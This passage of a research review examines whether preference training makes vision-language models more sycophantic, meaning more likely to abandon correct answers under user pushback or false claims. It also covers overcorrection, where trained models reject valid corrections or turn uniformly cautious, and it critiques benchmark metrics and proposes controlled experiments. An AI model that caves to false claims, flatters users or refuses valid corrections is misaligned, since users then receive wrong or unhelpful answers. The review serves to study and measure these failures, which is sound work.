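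The experiment also does not show that DPO works better than SFT, since DPO used ten times as many synthetic examples and did not mix them with ordinary ones, as SFT did. The training and test questions came from the same collection, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the effect extends to other kinds of question.

The experiment shows that a model's response to pushback can change greatly while its hallucination benchmark score barely changes. LLaVA-1.5's deference rate fell by 89 points after DPO, while its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if objects are present in an image, rose from 85.9 to 86.6. Its average over six general benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 62.2. These scores might have been just as stable if preference training had increased deference by as much.

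### Directing the model's attention to the image

Overcorrection also appeared when Li and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5 attend more to the image without further training. The SFT and DPO versions gave more weight to the image in the network's upper layers, so the researchers increased that weight directly in the original model. Its deference rate fell from 94.6% to 64.4%, but its acceptance of valid corrections fell slightly more, from 98.6% to 67.0%. The accuracy of its first answers rose slightly, from 84.7% to 88.3%. More attention to the image may therefore help a model answer the question without helping it judge the user's objection.

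Hong and Quan's DPO experiment, which did not include user pushback, also made a model too cautious. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of step-by-step answers, hoping to reduce what they call visual sycophancy. Accuracy on complex reasoning rose by 24 points. But accuracy on hallucination questions fell from 85.4% to 46.3% because the model became uniformly cautious on yes/no questions.

### Overcorrection after SFT, and what reflection recovered

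Overcorrection can occur without preference training. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (EMNLP 2025), Pi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on conversations in which the user is misleading and the answer stays true to the image. They compared this ordinary SFT with reflective tuning, another supervised method, which trains the model to describe the image, consider whether the user's opinion is misleading or corrective, and then answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples, which include both kinds of opinion.

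| Model | Deference rate | True-claim acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| + SFT | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| + reflective tuning | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 19.3% | 41.7% |
| + SFT | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| + reflective tuning | 6.6% | 25.2% |

These rates combine results for suggested answers and pushback. Reflective tuning cut deference by about two thirds or more, while Qwen2-VL kept most of its tendency to accept valid corrections and LLaVA-1.5 kept more than half. By the same bell-curve calculation, it also made both models better at telling valid opinions from misleading ones, which none of the MM-SY methods did.

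After SFT, LLaVA-1.5 seems to have learned to answer as if the earlier conversation had not happened. It scored between 1,319 and 1,333 in all seven test conditions, whether the user was right, wrong or silent. In one condition, Pi and colleagues put a wrong answer in the model's earlier turn and had the user object to it. The model didn't stick to that answer, and scored about the same as when it saw the question alone. Pi and colleagues interpret the results slightly differently, saying that SFT taught the models to favour their original responses.

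*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a system that asks the model for five fresh judgements when the user disputes a moral judgement about an image. The system deliberately withholds the earlier answer and the objection from the model. This removes the social pressure, but also prevents the user from supplying a detail that the model missed.

Much of what reflective tuning recovered came from the reflection step. When Pi and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL to describe the image and answer without reflecting in between, it accepted only 10.2% of valid opinions. But asking the untrained model to follow the reflective tuning steps raised its deference rate from 13.0% to 35.1%, and its true-claim acceptance from 34.4% to 60.0%. Writing out the reasoning also made the model take about three and a half times as long to answer.

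The same LLaVA-1.5 model has a deference rate of 94.6% on MM-SY and 19.3% on Pi and colleagues' test. Users in MM-SY name a specific wrong option, while those in Pi and colleagues' test voice a mild opinion or simply object. The tests also use different questions, so a rate from one can't serve as a baseline for a preference-trained model measured on the other.

### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published a pushback test that compares LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V, Silkie or RLAIF-V with the model it started from. MM-SY shows the effect of DPO with preference pairs about pushback, and Pi and colleagues tested only supervised training. Neither study shows how a model responds to pushback after training on ordinary preferences about images, so we don't know whether those four projects made their models defer more or less when a user objects.

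*When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) credits work such as LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V with making models more helpful and safer, but warns that reward models often miss sycophancy. The warning is a reason to run before-and-after tests, but it isn't a test result.

A researcher could compare each trained model with its starting model: LLaVA-RLHF with LLaVA-SFT+, RLHF-V with Muffin after its VQAv2 fine-tuning, Silkie with Qwen-VL-Chat, and RLAIF-V 7B with LLaVA-1.5 7B. MM-SY already provides a deference rate for LLaVA-1.5 7B, but at 94.6% it could fall a long way and could hardly rise. To detect an increase, a researcher would also need milder objections, like those that gave LLaVA-1.5 a rate of 19.3%.

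Inspecting the preference data cannot replace testing the model before and after training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a text-only model, OLMo 3, that gave in to pushback significantly more after DPO, although researchers found almost no sign of sycophancy in its preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces such increases to the models that generated the answers. These models can pass on their sycophancy through answer pairs that look neutral.

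### Medical models that hallucinate less and give in more

Without a direct test, one indirect approach is to compare how much models hallucinate with how well they resist pushback. In *To Agree or To Be Right?*, Aranya and Desai (2026) found that models that hallucinated less resisted pushback less well. They tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three general-purpose and three medical, on 1,151 questions about radiology and pathology images. After a correct answer, they told the model that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or official guidelines supported a different answer.

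They did not count false statements to measure hallucination. Their score, L-VASE, measures how uncertain the model is about its next words once the image's contribution has been amplified:

$$\text{L-VASE}=H\big(\mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{weak}}-\alpha\,\ell_{\text{dist}}\big)\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{weak}}$ and $\ell_{\text{dist}}$ are the model's raw scores for possible next tokens when the image is slightly and heavily blurred, respectively, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The softmax turns the result into probabilities. The entropy $H$ is low when one token is far more likely than the rest. The table shows results for the 451 questions in VQA-RAD, one of the three datasets.

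| Model | L-VASE (lower is better) | Mean confidence | Kept its correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.309 | 0.914 | 0.0% |
| MedGemma | 0.492 | 0.943 | 2.7% |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.626 | 0.786 | 13.9% |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.663 | 0.602 | 5.0% |
| IDEFICS2 | 0.711 | 0.833 | 30.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.944 | 0.755 | 0.6% |

The two models with the lowest hallucination scores almost always gave in, while IDEFICS2 resisted most despite a high hallucination score. Averaged over all three datasets, five of the models rank in the same order on both measures, so those that hallucinated more also resisted more. LLaVA-1.5 is an exception, since it has the worst hallucination score but almost never resists.

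The reported correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Aranya and Desai correlated L-VASE with a deference score that weights each surrender by the model's confidence in its original answer:

$$\mathrm{CCS}=\frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{p=1}^{3} c_i\,\mathbb{1}[\text{caved}_{i,p}]$$

Here $N$ is the number of correctly answered questions, $c_i$ is the model's confidence in answer $i$, and the last term is 1 if the model gave in to pressure $p$ and 0 otherwise. If a model always gives in, its score equals its mean confidence. Qwen3-VL's score of 0.915 on VQA-RAD is almost identical to its mean confidence of 0.914. Confident models also tend to have low entropy, so the two scores could move in opposite directions even if hallucination and deference were unrelated.

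The correlation across all 18 combinations of model and dataset was −0.53 (p = 0.023), but the combinations aren't independent because they come from only six models, each measured on three datasets. With one average per model, the correlation was −0.49 and not statistically significant. The test also lacks a control in which the user's correction is valid. And it may be reasonable for a small model to yield to five radiologists, since they may be more likely to be right.

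Aranya and Desai suggest that stronger RLHF or instruction tuning may have made some models both more accurate and more obedient, but they did not test this explanation. LLaVA-1.5 fits it badly, since it gave in almost every time without any preference training.

### When the image makes no difference to the answer's stability

In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the image instead. They gave a frontier vision-language model 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, each with either the real medical image or a blank one. They then challenged its answers over ten turns, by either asking whether it was sure or claiming that three specialists agreed on another option.

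If seeing the evidence made the model's answers firmer, it should have abandoned them more often when the image was blank. The first claim about specialists overturned 94.4% of answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one, a difference of two questions. Simple doubt overturned 62.5% with the real image and 51.8% with the blank one, which is the opposite of the expected pattern but could be due to chance. The study is small, and two identical runs disagreed on 5–8% of first answers, so the image could still have a modest effect.

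The two kinds of pressure produced different failures. When the user claimed that specialists favoured a particular option, the model switched to that option in all 110 cases where it changed its first answer, then mostly stayed with it. When the user only expressed doubt, the model kept changing its answer, on average 7.4 times in ten turns.

Reading the image correctly did little to stop the model from deferring. In one case, it read a heart tracing correctly and explicitly ruled out a particular kind of heart attack. After one challenge in favour of that diagnosis, it changed its description of the tracing and accepted the diagnosis. The model gave up its correct answer at the first challenge on all four questions that it could answer only with the image.

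Pi and colleagues' resolution test had also suggested that image quality only slightly affects how often a model changes its answers. InternVL2-8B changed 19.5% of its answers at the original resolution and 22.2% at one sixteenth of it. Grounded preference data may thus make a model's first answer more accurate without making the model firmer under pushback. But Felizzi and colleagues' users never made a specific false claim about what the image shows, such as pointing to an abnormality that isn't there. A model that uses the image might resist such claims better, but Felizzi and colleagues leave this test to future work.

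### Why comparing different models cannot isolate preference training

Aranya and Desai's models differ in their language models, vision encoders and training data as well as in any preference stage, and any of these could explain why one gives in more than another. Li and colleagues report that eight of the ten models in MM-SY use language models that had no RLHF, yet those eight models' deference rates range from 28.8% to 94.6%. Felizzi and colleagues also tested a second frontier model on 38 of their questions. With the real image, the claim about specialists overturned 34.2% of its answers, a far smaller share than for the first model, but this doesn't show which part of training made the difference.

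Comparing different released models can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose one model has a deference rate of 50% after SFT, and its developer releases it without preference training. Another has a rate of 90% after SFT, and preference training lowers it to 70%. Comparing the released models would suggest that preference training raised deference by 20 points, when it lowered the second model's rate by 20 points.

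InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 are easier to compare than other MM-SY models because InstructBLIP is BLIP-2 with added instruction tuning, a form of SFT. InstructBLIP's average deference rate is 68.8%, compared with 38.3% for BLIP-2. The increase came entirely from suggestive and forceful objections. For polite objections, the rate fell from 34.7% to 25.7%, so a test that used only those would have missed the increase. Because average deference was higher after instruction tuning, much of a preference-trained model's deference may come from SFT.

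## Attributing a change to the preference stage

Testing one model before and after its preference stage avoids comparing different models, but it doesn't prove that the preferences caused a change. The stage also gives the model more training, new prompts and often better answers than its own. Separating these causes takes a few extra training runs.

### Training the right comparison models

All runs should start from the last checkpoint (saved version of the model) before the preference stage. For RLHF-V, this is the version fine-tuned on VQAv2. The choice matters because that fine-tuning produced half of the total improvement.

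| Further training | What it shows |
|---|---|
| None | How much the model deferred before the preference stage |
| SFT on the preferred answers alone | The effect of more training, new prompts and better answers |
| Preference training on the pairs | The effect of the whole stage |
| Preference training with the labels reversed | Whether the labels determine the direction of the change |

If SFT on the preferred answers changes deference as much as preference training does, learning from comparisons had no measurable additional effect on deference. The SFT run still partly reflects preferences, because a judge chose its answers. Another SFT run on a randomly chosen answer from each pair would show how much that choice matters.

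*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* includes both controls for the text-only model OLMo 3 7B. The model gave in to pushback on 12% of questions before DPO and 32% afterwards. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of this increase, so most of it depended on the contrast with worse answers. After DPO on a subset of the data, the model gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed, although the prompts and answers were the same.

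The runs should use the same prompts and images, make the same number of passes over the data, and have their settings tuned with equal effort. Better settings doubled the share of false presuppositions that LLaVA-1.5 rejected after Antidote training, so uneven tuning could make either method look better.

Each kind of training also needs several runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Suppose the deference rate varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A difference must then reach about 9 points with three runs of each kind, or about 4 points with ten, before chance is an unlikely explanation. A released checkpoint comes from a single run, and testing it on more questions does not show how another run would have turned out.

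### Testing every form of false claim, with a true counterpart

Researchers should test each model on false presuppositions, suggested answers and pushback, because a model that resists one often does not resist the others. Each false claim also needs a true counterpart. For presuppositions and suggested answers, swapping the image is enough to create one, since "What colour is the cat?" has a false presupposition for the empty street and a true one for a picture with a cat.

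Valid and invalid pushback are harder to match for difficulty, because valid corrections normally follow wrong answers, which mostly occur on hard questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing the model's first answer themselves. They ran every question with both possible first answers, then had the user object. With the street picture, the model would say there is no cat in one conversation and that there is a cat in the other. The user's objection is wrong in the first conversation and right in the second, but the picture and its difficulty are the same.

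Huang and Cai also included a neutral second turn, in which the user mentions looking at the question again that evening. After such a remark, an early checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B abandoned its assigned answer 46% of the time. Without this control, a test would count all of those changes as giving in to the user.

The wording of the objection affects a model's deferral rate more than it affects comparisons between models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* used 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake. Six further objections that named a wrong answer raised every model's rate but mostly preserved the ranking. A before-and-after test therefore needs the same wording at both checkpoints, and preferably more than one wording.

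### Less deference but worse judgement

The deference rate alone is not enough. Suppose preference training lowers a model's acceptance of false claims from 40% to 20%, and its acceptance of true claims from 95% to 70%. Anyone who looked only at false claims would conclude that training had halved deference.

The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks only slightly, from 55 to 50 points. But this gap can change when a model merely becomes more reluctant to agree, which the bell-curve calculation used earlier takes into account. That calculation rests on a standard measure called d-prime, the distance between the bell curves for true and false claims:

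$$d' = z(\text{true-claim acceptance}) - z(\text{deference rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that accepts true and false claims equally often has a d-prime of zero. In the example, the values are

$$d'_{\text{before}} = 1.645-(-0.253)\approx 1.90,\qquad d'_{\text{after}} = 0.524-(-0.842)\approx 1.37$$

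After training, the model contradicts users more but is worse at telling true claims from false ones. If training had only made it more reluctant to agree, it would still have accepted about 85% of true claims when its deference rate reached 20%. The gap between these two rates would then have widened from 55 to 65 points even though the model's judgement had not improved.

Detecting a change in d-prime takes more questions than detecting a change in deference. With 100 true and 100 false claims at each checkpoint, the fall in deference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.002), but the fall in d-prime would not be (p ≈ 0.09). With 200 of each, the p-value for d-prime drops to about 0.02. The formula for d-prime also fails when either acceptance rate is 0% or 100%, as with LLaVA-1.5's acceptance of true presuppositions on CP-Bench. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances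 and 0.5 to the number of rejections, for both true and false claims. D-prime also assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, so it is best to report both acceptance rates alongside it.

### Why matching length is not enough

Preference training may also change how much a model includes in its answers, and comparing answers of equal length does not fully correct for this. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, examined four public models preference-trained from LLaVA-1.5 7B. The table gives results for descriptions of 500 photographs.

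| Model | Object mentions that were invented | Real objects named | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 |

All four trained models named fewer real objects as well as fewer invented ones, although RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer than the original model's. Lee then made the original LLaVA-1.5 end its descriptions earlier, to match the share of real objects that each trained model named. This adjustment involved no training, but it reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's reduction in invented objects, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On another 500 photographs, the figures were 58%, 61% and 74%.

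When Lee matched the number of words instead, early stopping seemed to explain none of RLAIF-V's improvement, 14% of CHAIR-DPO's and 22% of CSR's. Comparing models at equal length would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of preference training. HA-DPO's measurable advantage disappeared when it was compared with a version of LLaVA-1.5 that named as many real objects.

The same method works for deference. A researcher can make the starting model more reluctant to agree until it accepts the same share of true claims as the trained model, then compare how many false claims each model accepts. With fixed answer options, this only requires subtracting a constant from the score of the agreeing option. In the invented example, the starting model would accept about 8.5% of false claims once it matched the trained model's 70% acceptance of true ones. The trained model accepts 20% of false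 claims, so this adjustment would have worked better than the preference training.

### How scoring can create a finding

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the scoring rule is faulty. Earlier versions of *To See or To Please* classified 75.9% of cases as visual sycophancy, in which a model registers that an image is blank but makes up an answer anyway. In the current version, Hong and Quan corrected the figure to 28.1%. They ran no new experiments and changed only the rule for deciding whether the model had made up an answer.

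The old rule counted a model's answer as made up if the model gave it a higher probability than a prewritten refusal, such as "The image is completely black." But a model nearly always gives its own answer a higher probability than text it didn't write, even when its own answer is a refusal. Hong and Quan applied the rule to 6,828 cases. It counted 6,827 as made up, and 4,299 of these were refusals. Under the new rule, a language model judges whether the answer makes something up or refuses.

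The error even reversed comparisons between models. Under the old rule, Qwen3-VL-8B seemed far more prone to visual sycophancy than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B (96.6% against 72.4%), but under the new rule it is far less prone (3.9% against 25.5%). The correlation between a model's accuracy and its rate of visual sycophancy changed from +0.60 to −0.65. Hong and Quan withdrew their claims that visual sycophancy dominates and that models no longer refuse. The old results already gave reason to doubt the rule, which assigned 98.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's cases to visual sycophancy even though the model made up answers for only 1.1% of the blank images.

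Hong and Quan also used the old labels to select 3,087 preference pairs for training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In each pair, the model's answer to the full image was preferred over its answer to the blank one. After DPO, the share of blank images for which the model made up an answer rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They conclude that the model had memorised the preferred text without learning to use the image. The faulty labels suggest another explanation, that DPO mostly taught the model not to refuse. On the test questions, about two thirds of the cases that the old rule labelled as visual sycophancy for this model were refusals, and the training pairs may have been similar.

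Evasive answers pose the same danger in a test of deference. Suppose a model accepts 50 of 100 false claims and corrects the other 50. After preference training, it accepts 30, corrects 40 and answers "I can't tell" to 30. Deference fell from 50% to 30% if evasions count as resistance, but rose to 60% if they count as deference. A test should therefore report evasions separately. People should also check a sample of answers from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint produced them, since a judge may handle the two checkpoints' styles differently.

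### What happened to text-only models

No study seems to have run this full comparison on a vision-language model trained on ordinary preference data, so the best stage-by-stage evidence comes from text-only models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. One of their tests, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. The questions cover mathematics and medicine, and the objections range from a simple contradiction to one supported by a citation. The table gives the rates in percent.

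| Model | Before SFT (base model) | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training lowered the rate for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it slightly for OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models agreed with users' opinions and whether they flattered users when giving advice, which makes nine comparisons in all. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, by an average of 3.6, and left one unchanged. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3.

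Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, since the models scored about as high on sycophancy after SFT as at the end of training. The benchmark results support this for these three models, but their analysis of the training data is less convincing. They estimate that the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and that both kinds of data were about equally sycophantic. But DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and by their own measure the preferred answers were more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three models' data. They also left out SycEval's measure of valid corrections, so the lower rates for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 could reflect overcorrection.

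*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families and separated two causes of a changed answer, the lead and the push. The lead is how strongly a model prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, measured as the difference in log-probability. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

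Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 70% and the suggested one 10%, a lead of $\log 7\approx1.9$ in log-probability. If the user's claim shifts this by 2 toward the suggested answer, the model switches. After further training, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, a lead of about 4.6, and even a shift of 4 leaves the answer unchanged. The deference rate falls even though the user's claim has twice the influence. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. Such a model may look less deferential only because it is more confident, and that confidence also makes it less likely to accept valid corrections when it is wrong.

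They found that deference to suggested answers and deference to pushback had different origins. Every base model already gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger. But when the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while all the later checkpoints gave in more often. In Tülu 3, the tendency to give in was strongest after SFT and weaker after DPO. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

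### Where the text studies disagree

The two studies disagree about whether base models give in to pushback. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of Tülu 3. It abandoned 59.0% of its correct answers on SycEval, but at most about 20% after a bare objection in Yao and colleagues' test, however large the answer's lead. The kind of objection probably explains much of the difference. When Yao and colleagues had the user name another answer, the model switched about half the time, and SycEval's users also propose answers, often with arguments. Yang and colleagues also had to filter out malformed replies from the base models, which makes those models' scores less certain.

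The two studies largely agree on the preference stage. Tülu 3 gave in less after DPO in both, and the OLMo models gave in more, although the studies tested different versions. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports the same directions, and its experiments help explain them. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data with these two models, the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in more than doubled instead of falling slightly. The direction of the change therefore depended on the preference data as well as the starting model.

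The size of the effect is still in dispute. OLMo 3's rate rose by 3.3 points on SycEval but by 20 points in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers*. SycEval's forceful objections already overturned 60.5% of correct answers before DPO, which left less room for an increase. The other study used short objections and 1,000 questions that every model had answered correctly, and this weaker pressure may have revealed an effect that SycEval's objections hid.

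The check recommended earlier for preference datasets would show that the same data clearly reward accuracy, but training on them made OLMo 3 give in more often. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred in 10.6% of cases, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports that filtering out 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the behaviour only slightly.

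Huang and Cai's results, from 741 checkpoints of 30 text-only models, suggest that averages can also hide changes. In most of the models, the tendency to give in appeared before SFT, and later training raised or lowered it. Later training had much more influence on which questions a model gave in on. For the standard version of OLMo 3 7B, they used earlier checkpoints to predict those questions, after accounting for how each checkpoint answered without pressure. Using the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining prediction error, and using the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. Suppose a vision-language model accepts 30 of 100 false claims both before and after preference training, but 15 of the claims it accepts are new. The risks to users have changed even though the deference rate is the same. A before-and-after test should therefore count both newly accepted and newly rejected claims.

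### What may not transfer to images

A text-only model has to answer these questions from memory or by reasoning, while a vision-language model can check a claim against the picture. Preference training could teach it to make that check, which has no direct equivalent in the text tests. But if Pi and colleagues are right that models are less confident about images, the same pressure from a user would change more of their answers.

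The text studies also provide little evidence about false presuppositions. Yang and colleagues' closest measure is whether a model accepts the assumptions behind a user's subjective statement. Most of the models often did so even before SFT, and later training changed this little. But these assumptions are matters of opinion, unlike the presence of a cat in an image.

Image preference data also come from different sources. In LLaVA-RLHF and RLAIF-V, a single model wrote both answers in each pair, and in RLHF-V people edited one model's answers. The mechanism found in OLMo 3, where the author of the preferred answers gave in more than the author of the rejected ones, should therefore matter less. VLFeedback is closer to OLMo 3, because its answers came from twelve models. For such data, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* suggests comparing the average sycophancy of the models behind the preferred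 and rejected answers:

$$\log\frac{s_C}{s_R},\qquad s_C=\frac{\sum_i n_i\sigma_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is how often model $i$ gives in, and $n_i$ is the number of preferred answers it wrote. The same average over the rejected answers gives $s_R$. Across 15 text-only models trained on answers from different pairs of models, this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often they gave in after training.

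This reasoning suggests that training on VLFeedback reduces deference. GPT-4V wrote many of the preferred answers. It resisted false presuppositions better than any other model on MAD-Bench and gave in to pushback far less often than LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SY. If the models that wrote the rejected answers deferred more, the ratio is below 1 and its logarithm is negative, so Silkie should defer less than Qwen-VL-Chat. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction, and a relationship found in text-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters may not hold for images.

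Earlier preference training can also affect a vision-language model before its own preference stage begins. Its language model may already have had preference training, and its SFT data may come from another model that had it. For example, GPT-4 wrote the conversations used to train LLaVA, so LLaVA's SFT checkpoint may already reflect GPT-4's preference training. Yang and colleagues point out the same problem with SFT data for text-only models. A controlled comparison therefore measures what the multimodal preference stage adds, not the total effect of human feedback on the finished model.

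### Open models for a direct test

Few vision-language models have public checkpoints from before and after the preference stage. Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss research institutions, comes close to providing them. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe separate releases of the 8-billion-parameter version from before SFT and after each of SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. They also released the preference data. The right baseline for DPO is the reinforcement-learning checkpoint, because that stage comes between SFT and DPO and includes images.

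Apertus 1.5's DPO and final alignment stages use only text. Comparing its checkpoints from before and after these stages would show whether training on text preferences changes how much the model defers to false claims about images. This matters because many vision-language models are built on language models that have already gone through preference training. The comparison would not show how training on feedback about image answers affects deference.

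The models that Lee tested are better suited to that question. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO are all public, started from LLaVA-1.5 7B, and were trained on preferences about images. Lee checked that the test software ran these models correctly and left out two others for which the software had not been validated. A researcher could run all three forms of false claim and their true counterparts on these four models and LLaVA-1.5 7B without training anything. That would show whether deference rose or fell, but attributing the change to the preferences would still require an SFT run on the preferred answers.
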